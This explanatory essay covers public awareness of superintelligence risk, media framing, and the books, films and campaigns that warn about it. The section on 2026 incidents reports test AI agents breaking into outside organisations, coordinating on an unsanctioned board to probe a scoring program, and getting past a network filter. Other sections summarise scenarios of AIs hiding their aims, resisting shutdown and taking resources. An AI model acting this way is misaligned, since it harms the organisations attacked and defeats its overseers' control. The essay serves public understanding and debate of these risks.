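# Public Awareness of Superintelligence Risk, Its Media Framing, and the Case for Preparing Society

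## What superintelligence means and how public attention to its risks is studied

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Some AI researchers, authors and company executives think that developers may build it within years or decades, and that it could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of a say over its own future. They have warned the public through books, open letters, interviews and news stories, and some of them argue that governments and institutions should prepare before such a system exists. Other researchers think the alarm is premature, or that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Both camps also make claims about what the public knows, what frightens people and how warnings affect them. Social scientists test these claims with polls, experiments and studies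 of news coverage.

### The terms

Writers define superintelligence differently. The explainer in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* lists three levels of AI: narrow AI, which does single tasks; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals human ability; and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every domain. These levels are easy to remember but fit real systems badly. A current chatbot does thousands of different tasks, beats most people at some of them and fails at others that a child can manage. A looser definition of AGI, as AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual work, fits such systems better, but "roughly" and "most" are vague enough that two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI.

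Lawmakers have had to define superintelligence more exactly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to ban it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the definition as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Because either condition is enough, the ban could cover a dangerous system that is no cleverer than a person at most things.

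An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but live under machines they can never overrule would therefore count. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share offering prospectus.

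Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It can be local and brief, as when one company loses control of one system for a weekend, and most of its possible forms are far less severe than human extinction.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Each generation of AI does research faster, but progress could still slow because the remaining improvements may get harder to find and experiments still need chips, electricity and time.

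### The argument for catastrophe in outline

Versions of the argument differ in detail. Most of them share these steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI more capable than people, and their systems keep improving. At some point one of the companies succeeds, perhaps suddenly if AI has taken over AI research.
2. Developers do not write such a system's behaviour line by line. They train it, which means that an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. The finished system may steer towards something that merely went along with high scores during training, and nobody can yet read the numbers reliably enough to find out.
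3. Whatever outcome the system steers towards, it will usually get further if it keeps running, if it has more money and computers, and if nobody alters its aim. A capable system would therefore tend to resist shutdown although no one built in a wish to survive. ("Aim" here carries no claim about feelings. A chess program steers towards checkmate in the same sense.)
4. Human attempts to correct or stop the system fail, because it plans, persuades and writes code better than the people trying.
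5. The system puts energy, land and materials to uses that leave out human welfare, and people lose the means to live or any power over what happens next. Nobody gets a second try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who brought the argument to a wide readership with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, treat the whole chain as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Others get off at different steps. Some doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence at all; some think training will instil roughly the right aims; some expect weaker systems to fail in visible and correctable ways first. Small differences add up quickly here. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, supposing the ones before it have happened, ends with a 33% chance of catastrophe. At 50% a step, the result is 3%. (Defenders of the argument reply that multiplying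 along one chain understates the danger if several chains lead to the same place.)

Powerful AI could also lead to disaster while under human control, if people use it to attack others. When Americans were asked to choose between the two fears in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), more chose misuse by humans. Researchers cannot distinguish these fears with a poll question that mentions only "the dangers of AI".

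### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most public discussion of loss of control relied on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. Then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.) Between 11 and 13 July, agents from that test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

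METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to get a copy of the answers.

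On 30 July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 and one internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot.

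These cases are decent evidence for a modest version of the second and fourth steps above. Agents used unauthorised means to improve a score, and a leading company took about a week to learn that the attacker was its own software. The cases are much weaker evidence for the other steps, because the companies had assigned the agents to hack, whoever configured the tests is partly to blame, and people stopped the agents once they noticed.

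### Framing, agenda setting and salience

A journalist can tell the Hugging Face story in more than one way without getting a fact wrong. Here are two invented openings:

*About 700 AI agents broke out of a company test in July, coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised and attacked another firm. Researchers who have long warned that people could lose control of AI see a preview of worse.*

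*OpenAI ran a hacking test in July without sealing it off, and its software broke into another firm's systems. The company took about a week to trace the attack to itself, and security specialists want to know who inspects such tests.*

The two openings differ in what communication researchers call framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that a certain reading of it, its causes and its remedies stands out. The first opening presents the agents as the actors and the technology as the cause, so the natural remedy is to slow down or stop. In the second, a company is the actor and its carelessness is the cause, which points to inspection and liability as the remedy. A reader of the second opening might be furious with OpenAI and never think about extinction.

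Agenda setting is the media's influence on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think of them. It depends on whether a story runs at all and how often. In the study that made the idea famous, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue had received. This match doesn't establish that coverage shaped the voters' priorities, since editors also cover what their audience already cares about.

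Salience is the weight a person gives an issue relative to others, for example when voting. A frame can change how people understand AI while its salience stays low, and heavy coverage can make AI in general more salient without making the fear of losing control of it more salient.

Researchers study the coverage through content analysis, systematically coding a sample of articles for topic, frame, tone and the people quoted. To learn how a message affects readers, they need a survey experiment. They would randomly assign half of the respondents to read the first opening and the other half to read the second, then compare their answers.

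### Hearing, believing, worrying and ranking

Headlines about public opinion often conflate having heard that superintelligence could be catastrophic, believing it, worrying about it, and ranking it above other problems. None of these guarantees the next. Many people have heard the argument and think it is science fiction. Someone can accept it but not worry, because they expect superintelligence in 2090. Someone else can worry a good deal and still vote based on rent and petrol prices. A survey respondent who first hears the idea from the interviewer can also sincerely say that it worries them.

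The Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September 2026 reports in its title that 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question's wording makes this a measure of worry. "Could potentially" hedges twice, and a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may answer "very concerned" as honestly as one who puts it at one in two. The figure therefore doesn't show how many Americans expect a catastrophe or how many would change their vote over the risk. Pollsters would need to ask for a probability or a yes-or-no forecast to measure belief, and have respondents rank AI alongside the cost of living, health care and immigration to measure its priority.

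### How the word changed in US politics

A further difficulty is that the word "superintelligence" has had more than one meaning in the United States since late September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The Associated Press article *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reports that a State Department official emailed staff of the bureau that handles the UN the same day, telling them to change every reference. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order on the name, and technology executives signed the separate, voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The change began a week before the accord, to which people often date it, and the order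 made it official.

Donald Trump's order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, confirmed the change for Axios and noted that it blurs the distinction between AI and the hypothetical kind that is more advanced than human intelligence. Business Today summarises the existing legal definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

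On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", although Scribner found that the White House's own websites still used the term. On 27 October he promised to ban it from "all relevant documents, and everything else". *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the new name "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology". This is framing in the strict sense, and it may not work as intended. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" frightens people, "super" sounds even more worrying (HotNews.ro, *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență”*).

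News readers now have to work out which sense of "superintelligence" a headline uses. In the Senate bill that Sanders introduced the day after Trump's UN speech, the word has its older sense of a future system, one that nobody should build. In official usage it covers AI that already exists, and the "Super Intelligence Force" takes its name from that usage (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Spelling does not reliably distinguish the two senses, because journalists also write the older one as two words, and respondents to telephone surveys cannot hear the difference.

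Census Bureau figures may show how this could affect surveys. Every two weeks, the bureau sends about 200,000 firms a questionnaire on business conditions (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the former name. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the round that ended on 1 November. The share answering "no" fell by nearly as much, from 65.8% to 61.9%, while the share answering "yes" barely changed. Respondents confused by the new wording would produce this pattern, but the published files do not show when that wording began, and nobody has established the cause.

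Search data have also become harder to interpret. TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reports that US searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order. In October 2026, this mostly looks like people looking up what the president meant, though a year earlier it might have been taken as growing interest in the risks.

The new sense has not replaced the old one. IBTimes UK cites a Washington Post count in which only about one in twelve posts on AI by Republican politicians since the order used it. In late November, The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reported that people in all 50 states still searched for "artificial intelligence" more often. The distortion in polls may therefore be small so far. It could also be partisan, if some respondents hear "super intelligence" as Trump's phrase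 and answer according to what they think of Trump. Readers can safely assume the older sense in a poll from before 22 September 2026 that asks about banning superintelligence. For a later poll, they need the full question, including any definition the interviewer read out.

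## The books and films that brought the warning to a general audience

I. J. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion appeared in a specialist series for computer scientists, and by later standards it was hardly a warning. Good began by claiming that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He barely examined that condition. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), one of the first popular books on the danger, the documentary maker James Barrat quotes notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening claim should now read "extinction".

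At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He doubted that anyone could prevent this, because whoever held back would lose out to competitors. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that people could at least try to prevent it. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, reached readers who built technology for a living. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines worried him more than nuclear bombs because they might copy themselves, and he asked scientists to give up research into the most dangerous of them. The essay got a great deal of attention, but very few people took up his proposal.

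### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, turned these fragments into a systematic case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote for academics and technically minded readers, but he opened with a simple fable. Some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it to help with their nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and they leave to look for one. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, without an owl to practise on. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends, but he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

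Much of the later literature uses concepts that Bostrom collected or named here. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In the famous illustration, a machine with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into paperclip factories without any hostility towards people. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while its makers can still switch it off, because doing so serves its goals better, and acts against them once it is strong enough. Good behaviour from a weak system in tests would therefore be poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

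Bostrom treats the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple formula:

*rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Once the AI does most of the research itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. Improvement is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but steady if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff, over days or even hours, was more likely than most people assume, and that it could give the leading project a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. The formula doesn't settle whether he was right, because nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave, and we still don't really know.

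He asked readers to do research, because he thought a few hundred talented people could make a difference to the problem of controlling such a system before anyone needed the answer. He also proposed that developers build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. In his preface, he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. Many of his examples assume that programmers will write a goal into the machine and that the trouble will come from wording it badly. That assumption has aged, because developers of current systems don't write goals in, and the 2025 book starts from that fact.

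### Four books for other readers

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, suited readers who would not have finished Bostrom's book. The title comes from a classification in which bacteria (Life 1.0) can redesign neither their bodies nor their behaviour within a lifetime, people (Life 2.0) can learn new behaviour, and Life 3.0 could also rebuild its own hardware. Tegmark begins with a story about a secret team whose AI, Prometheus, earns money from odd jobs online, then makes hit films, builds a media empire and finally gives its owners control of the world. He then sketches a dozen long-run futures, including one in which an AI rules as a benevolent dictator and one in which it keeps humans much as zookeepers keep animals. He asks readers only to think about which future they want and join the discussion.

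Stuart Russell had more authority with AI researchers than any earlier author of such a book, because many of them learned the subject from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the field was wrong to build machines that pursue a fixed objective. People who give a capable machine a slightly wrong objective are like King Midas, who suffered because he got exactly what he asked for. A robot sent to fetch coffee also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it's off. Russell proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do.

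A calculation shows why he thought uncertainty would help. Suppose that a robot's planned action could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth +10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead lets the owner decide, she stops it in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60%, the average value is +30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, and the robot does best by letting her decide. This result depends on the owner knowing what is good for her and on the robot remaining unsure, because a robot that is certain of a positive value gains nothing by deferring.

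Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, set AI beside other dangers in *The Precipice* (2020), which compared humanity's situation to walking along a narrow ledge above a drop. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Most of that risk came from AI that doesn't share human aims, which he put at one in ten. He estimated the risk at one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. He presented these figures as his own judgements, perhaps accurate to within a factor of three. He pointed out that the world spends more on ice cream than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it, and he wanted readers to consider giving money or a career to the problem.

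Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar. The book, read by politicians and business people, describes AI and synthetic biology as a wave that spreads because every earlier wave of useful technology has spread. Suleyman thought arguments about when superintelligence would arrive were mostly a distraction. He argued that failing to contain the wave risks catastrophe, but that containing it completely might require surveillance that no free society should accept. The book ends with ten steps towards a path between the two, including audits, control over the supply of chips, and treaties. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division, where he helps build the technology he warned about.

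### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025 for readers with no background in AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that spent many years on technical research before it turned to persuading the public, and Soares is its president. They argue that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a collection of early reviews, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the chance of survival at roughly 0.5% to 2%.

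The argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI through training rather than craft it. *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a summary on the Swiss news site Watson, concludes that developers train the system's outward behaviour, and that whatever aims it has develop as a by-product.

The book's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes by giving them drives such as hunger, lust and a taste for sweetness. On the savannah, those drives led to children fairly reliably. Contraception and artificial sweeteners now let people satisfy them without the reproductive benefit. An observer two million years ago could hardly have predicted sucralose from the rule "spread your genes".

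The book applies this to an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander goes through the versions in his review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest, which the book describes as too simple to be realistic, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day with constant delight. With one minor complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it has no use for people. With a larger one, certain strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation, much as opioids set off the reward system in humans, and Mink fills its future with nonsense. In the last version, it has come to prefer angry partners for no reason anyone could have foreseen. While Mink is still weak, it tells its makers that it wants good conversations, because that answer keeps them happy.

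Mink, the book's fictional AI, would be dangerous even without malice if it had a use for resources that people need. The book uses a parable to argue that people would lose the contest. Gods play a board game with species, and the god of the hominids announces that he has nearly won. The other gods point out that his apes have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god asks where in the ape's body the rocket fuel comes from. The parable is meant to show readers that they would also have trouble naming how something smarter would beat them. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, makes the same point with chess in a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*: it is easy to guess that the program Stockfish will win, even though its moves are hard to guess.

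The middle of the book is a story about an AI named Sable. During a test run on difficult maths problems, Sable works out how to carry its hidden aims into the version its company will sell to consumers. Copies of that version contact one another, steal money and computing power, and recruit lonely people who believe that Sable loves them. Sable then releases a virus that causes a barely noticeable cold and, a month later, an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Governments hand over more and more computers so that AI can look for cures. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and kills them either on purpose or as a side effect of its industry. The book presents this story as one example among many and says that the real events would differ.

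### The demand for a halt

Given these premises, safety rules for companies would be far too weak. Alexander says MIRI sees such moderate proposals as a hard hat against an asteroid. Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that stops further progress towards superintelligence. Anyone with a large cluster of AI chips would have to admit inspectors, and a private person could own only a handful of chips without a licence. The treaty would also ban research that makes training cheaper, since otherwise a small cluster would become dangerous after a few years. If a state outside the treaty built a prohibited data centre and ignored every warning, Yudkowsky and Soares think the members should be ready to bomb it, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. They expect the treaty to last decades and tentatively suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence.

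*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks politicians to say publicly that their country would stop developing superintelligence if the others did. It asks everyone else to talk about the problem, vote, protest and write to their representatives. MIRI collected pledges for a march on Washington that would take place if 100,000 people signed up, and offered help to reading groups, possibly including free copies of the book (*“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day*, 2025).

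Alexander thought the monitoring plan followed from the premises and resembled existing nuclear arms control. He complained that the book concentrates on the easy part, enforcing a ban, which major powers could probably do once they agreed to one, and has little on how they would come to agree.

### Reviews and replies

Clara Collier raised the most serious objection to the book's argument in her review for *Asterisk* magazine. Yudkowsky formed his views before 2010, when he expected hand-written AI programs and thought little of neural networks. The technology turned out completely different, but his conclusion stayed the same. Collier added that the way developers grow AI may even weaken the argument, because they train it on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking.

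Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that the type of AI had never been the crux. He wrote that the danger comes from any system powerful enough to do the ambitious things people want, and that systems nobody understands make matters worse. On human writing, he pointed to the book's online supplement, which argues roughly that a system can learn to predict what people write without coming to want what they want. This shows that human values don't automatically follow from human text, but not how far current training falls short of them, and a figure near 99% requires it to fall short almost every time. Another participant pressed this point, accusing Sabien of defending "hard to make safe" when the book claims "kills everyone". The evolution analogy has the same gap. People eat ice cream, which no ancestor ever saw, because it is sweet and fatty, and evolution favored a taste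 for both. Someone could accept the analogy and expect AI with somewhat skewed aims rather than utterly alien ones.

Emmett Shear, who endorsed the book and had briefly run OpenAI, thinks the danger comes from giving a superintelligent system a fixed goal. He would design one whose goals are stable but can develop. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI's preferences change in an inconsistent way, its present preferences conflict with its future ones, and it will rewrite itself to end the conflict. If the preferences change according to some higher rule, developers have to get that rule right, and the system may not let them fix a mistake. Shear acknowledged that he had no worked-out design. Yudkowsky's reply relies on an idealised mind that makes its own preferences consistent, which people, at least, seldom do.

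Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist best known as a critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of the book. He accepts that AI could go rogue and that governments should worry more, but he denies that a superintelligence would necessarily try to eliminate people or succeed if it tried. He argues that the disaster stories depend on a series of improbable events, so their combined probability is very low. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi replies that the book's argument requires only that an AI be indifferent to people, not that it hate them, and that a capable planner would have other routes ready. This reply does not establish that disaster is nearly certain, and Zvi himself calls the authors overconfident and would insert "probably" into the title.

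The economist Robin Hanson objected that the same reasoning would make any large change a catastrophe. If nobody can predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it, then human descendants may also come to want things their ancestors would find worthless. The shortest dismissals were the weakest. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the case superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and by Zvi's account offered little beyond a dispute over what "wanting" means. The *New York Times* reviewer complained that the book never defines "intelligence" or "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, replied that it defines them on pages 20 and 4, respectively.

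Even friendly readers disliked the story. Alexander recommended the book but thought Sable sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction, starting with an invented technique that makes the AI dangerous almost overnight. He helped write a rival scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. The cancer virus is still far-fetched, but one of the odder scenes now seems somewhat more plausible, because the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack found a way to coordinate, as the copies of Sable do.

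### *AI 2027* and online video

The rival scenario was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small group, published online in April 2025. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, at a cost of millions of dollars in shares. *AI 2027* narrates the near future month by month. A fictional American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and because of the race, nobody has time to check the evidence that the newest system is deceiving its makers. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down and switch to systems they can monitor, but a small committee ends up with alarming power.

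AI 2027 gives a year because a forecast with dates is easier to check and to argue with. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, which isn't clear from the title. The pace of the story depends heavily on their own guesses about how much AI would speed up AI research. About a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and has long encouraged people to work on AI risk.

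The same organisation made the scenario into a film of about half an hour, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, to bring the broader public into the conversation (80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025)). The makers expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by December 2025 (Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (2025)) and had passed 10 million by March 2026. It cost about $160,000 to produce, including staff time. Chana Messinger, who leads the video team, credits its cinematic look, its presenter Aric Floyd and its use of a story. The topic probably contributed a lot too, since a BBC World Service video on *AI 2027* was also unusually successful for its channel.

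The 8.9 million views came to only about 1.4 million hours, or nine and a half minutes each. The average viewer saw 29% of the film, so many people saw the set-up but left before either ending. Commenters complained about fearmongering, too much speculation and the treatment of China. Matt Reardon, a critic sympathetic to the cause, objected that the film never makes an argument. Messinger's team seems to have acted on this criticism. In a March 2026 video, they adapted the Sable story, went through the case for existential risk from loss of control, and said where they disagreed with the book. The video included interviews with Soares, Congressman Bill Foster and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump.

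Kokotajlo's group has also written a more hopeful sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction.

### Documentaries

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who co-directed it with Charlie Tyrell, appears as an anxious father-to-be who wants to know what world his child will grow up in. He talks first to people who expect disaster, then to people who expect cures and abundance, and then tries to make sense of both. The film-makers interviewed more than 40 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A producer sent over 80 emails seeking interviews in 2023 and received six answers, according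 to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026).

Experts in *The AI Doc* suggest five things viewers can do. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group whose co-founders appear in the film, offers a discussion guide, seven policy principles and a movement to join (Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*). Tristan Harris, a co-founder, hoped the film would be another *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film about Al Gore's climate lectures, but it earned far less in cinemas. *The AI Doc* took $646,020 in its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in total, from 786 cinemas over two weeks (The Numbers' *The AI Doc*, 2026). *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in the United States. At an assumed $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema, for at most 184,000 hours of viewing. The *AI 2027* video had more than seven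 times as many hours of viewing, for a small fraction of the effort. This comparison leaves out home viewing, and the documentary has since gone to the streaming service Peacock.

Roher interviewed Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the sceptical book *The AI Con*. She had believed that he wanted to inform his audience, but she turned against the film. In Muldowney and Bender (2026), *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, she and Decca Muldowney call it "hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that people who fear AI and people who sell it share an inflated idea of what it can do, so giving both sides screen time does not make the film balanced. They preferred Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a history of the field that premiered at the same Sundance festival as Roher's film. A third documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, played at the Tribeca festival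 in June, and one critic advised readers not to trust its title (Weitzman, 2026, *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*).

### What sales and endorsements can show

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists at number 7 in combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 in hardcover nonfiction, according to the post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025, and the British publisher scheduled a paperback for 17 September 2026.

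A book's rank doesn't show how many copies it sold, and the number can be smaller than people imagine. In one July week in 2025, the top title on Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) sold 38,357 copies, and the second sold 6,255. Autumn is a busier season, but the eighth-placed hardcover may well have sold no more than several thousand copies in its week. The best first-week total for any hardcover nonfiction book in 2026, as of June, was 300,000, for a book about Trump's second presidency (Associated Press' *New Trump book, ‘Regime Change,’ has sold 300,000 copies* (2026)). That total includes e-books, audio and orders that the publisher had yet to fill, as well as print.

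Organised supporters can also help get a book onto the bestseller list. Preorders count as first-week sales, and in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked readers to preorder for that reason. MIRI advised against buying copies purely to inflate the numbers, and nothing suggests that anyone cheated. Still, strong first-week sales partly reflect how many people already agreed with the book and were willing to pay for a copy they might not need. Steady sales a year later would be better evidence that it reached new readers, but the September 2025 lists don't cover that period.

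Endorsements have a different weakness, which is that they seem to support the same claim when they don't. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's AI centre, who doubts that AI development is heading towards human extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommends the book as a clear account of the risks but doesn't say how large he thinks they are. The journalist Matthew Yglesias accepts that superintelligence would be profoundly dangerous but doubts that it is close. The endorsements do show that respected people outside AI no longer fear for their reputation when they endorse such a book. In government, that fear persisted in 2025, when many members of Congress and officials praised the manuscript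 privately but declined to comment in public.

Reach also doesn't measure what the audience did next. Messinger admits that her team doesn't know who watches its videos or whether the videos change behaviour, and she values an hour of viewing at anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour on the organisation's website. Alexander describes a book as partly an excuse for a media campaign that leaves a paragraph's worth of ideas in the public mind, which would mean that most of the people a book influences never read it.

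A book can also have influence through very few readers. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book on his blog the following February, and in December 2015 both men helped found OpenAI, with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of all humanity. Both had other reasons, and nobody can say how much the book influenced their decision. If it did move them, its largest effect so far was to help start one of the companies that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop.

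## Two views on how to warn the public

People who share the fears in these books disagree about how to warn others. Some want to tell everyone outright that superintelligence could kill them. Others, often just as worried about extinction, would start with jobs, children and other matters people already care about. An older approach is to work quietly with officials and AI companies without involving the public.

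### The case for saying it plainly

MIRI explained its blunt approach in its 2024 communications strategy. The approach follows from MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt. Legislators usually win support for a bill by making concessions, so a bill meant to keep humanity alive would end up much weaker than first proposed. MIRI thinks legislators will hold out for a strong enough law only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their own children. A campaign that never mentions this could become popular without getting such a law passed.

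People often advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay inside the Overton window (the range of policies a politician can back without looking extreme), and not to lose credibility by sounding weird. MIRI declined for three reasons. Many organisations already take the diplomatic line, although many of their staff agree with MIRI in private. Audiences are tired of political language and can tell when someone is trying to manage them. Above all, nobody will take a step as drastic as a worldwide halt without hearing the whole reason for it. MIRI accepts that some people will stop inviting it. It also makes a smaller request, that governments and companies build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to.

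In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who mentions extinction with embarrassment teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He recalls a dinner where he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

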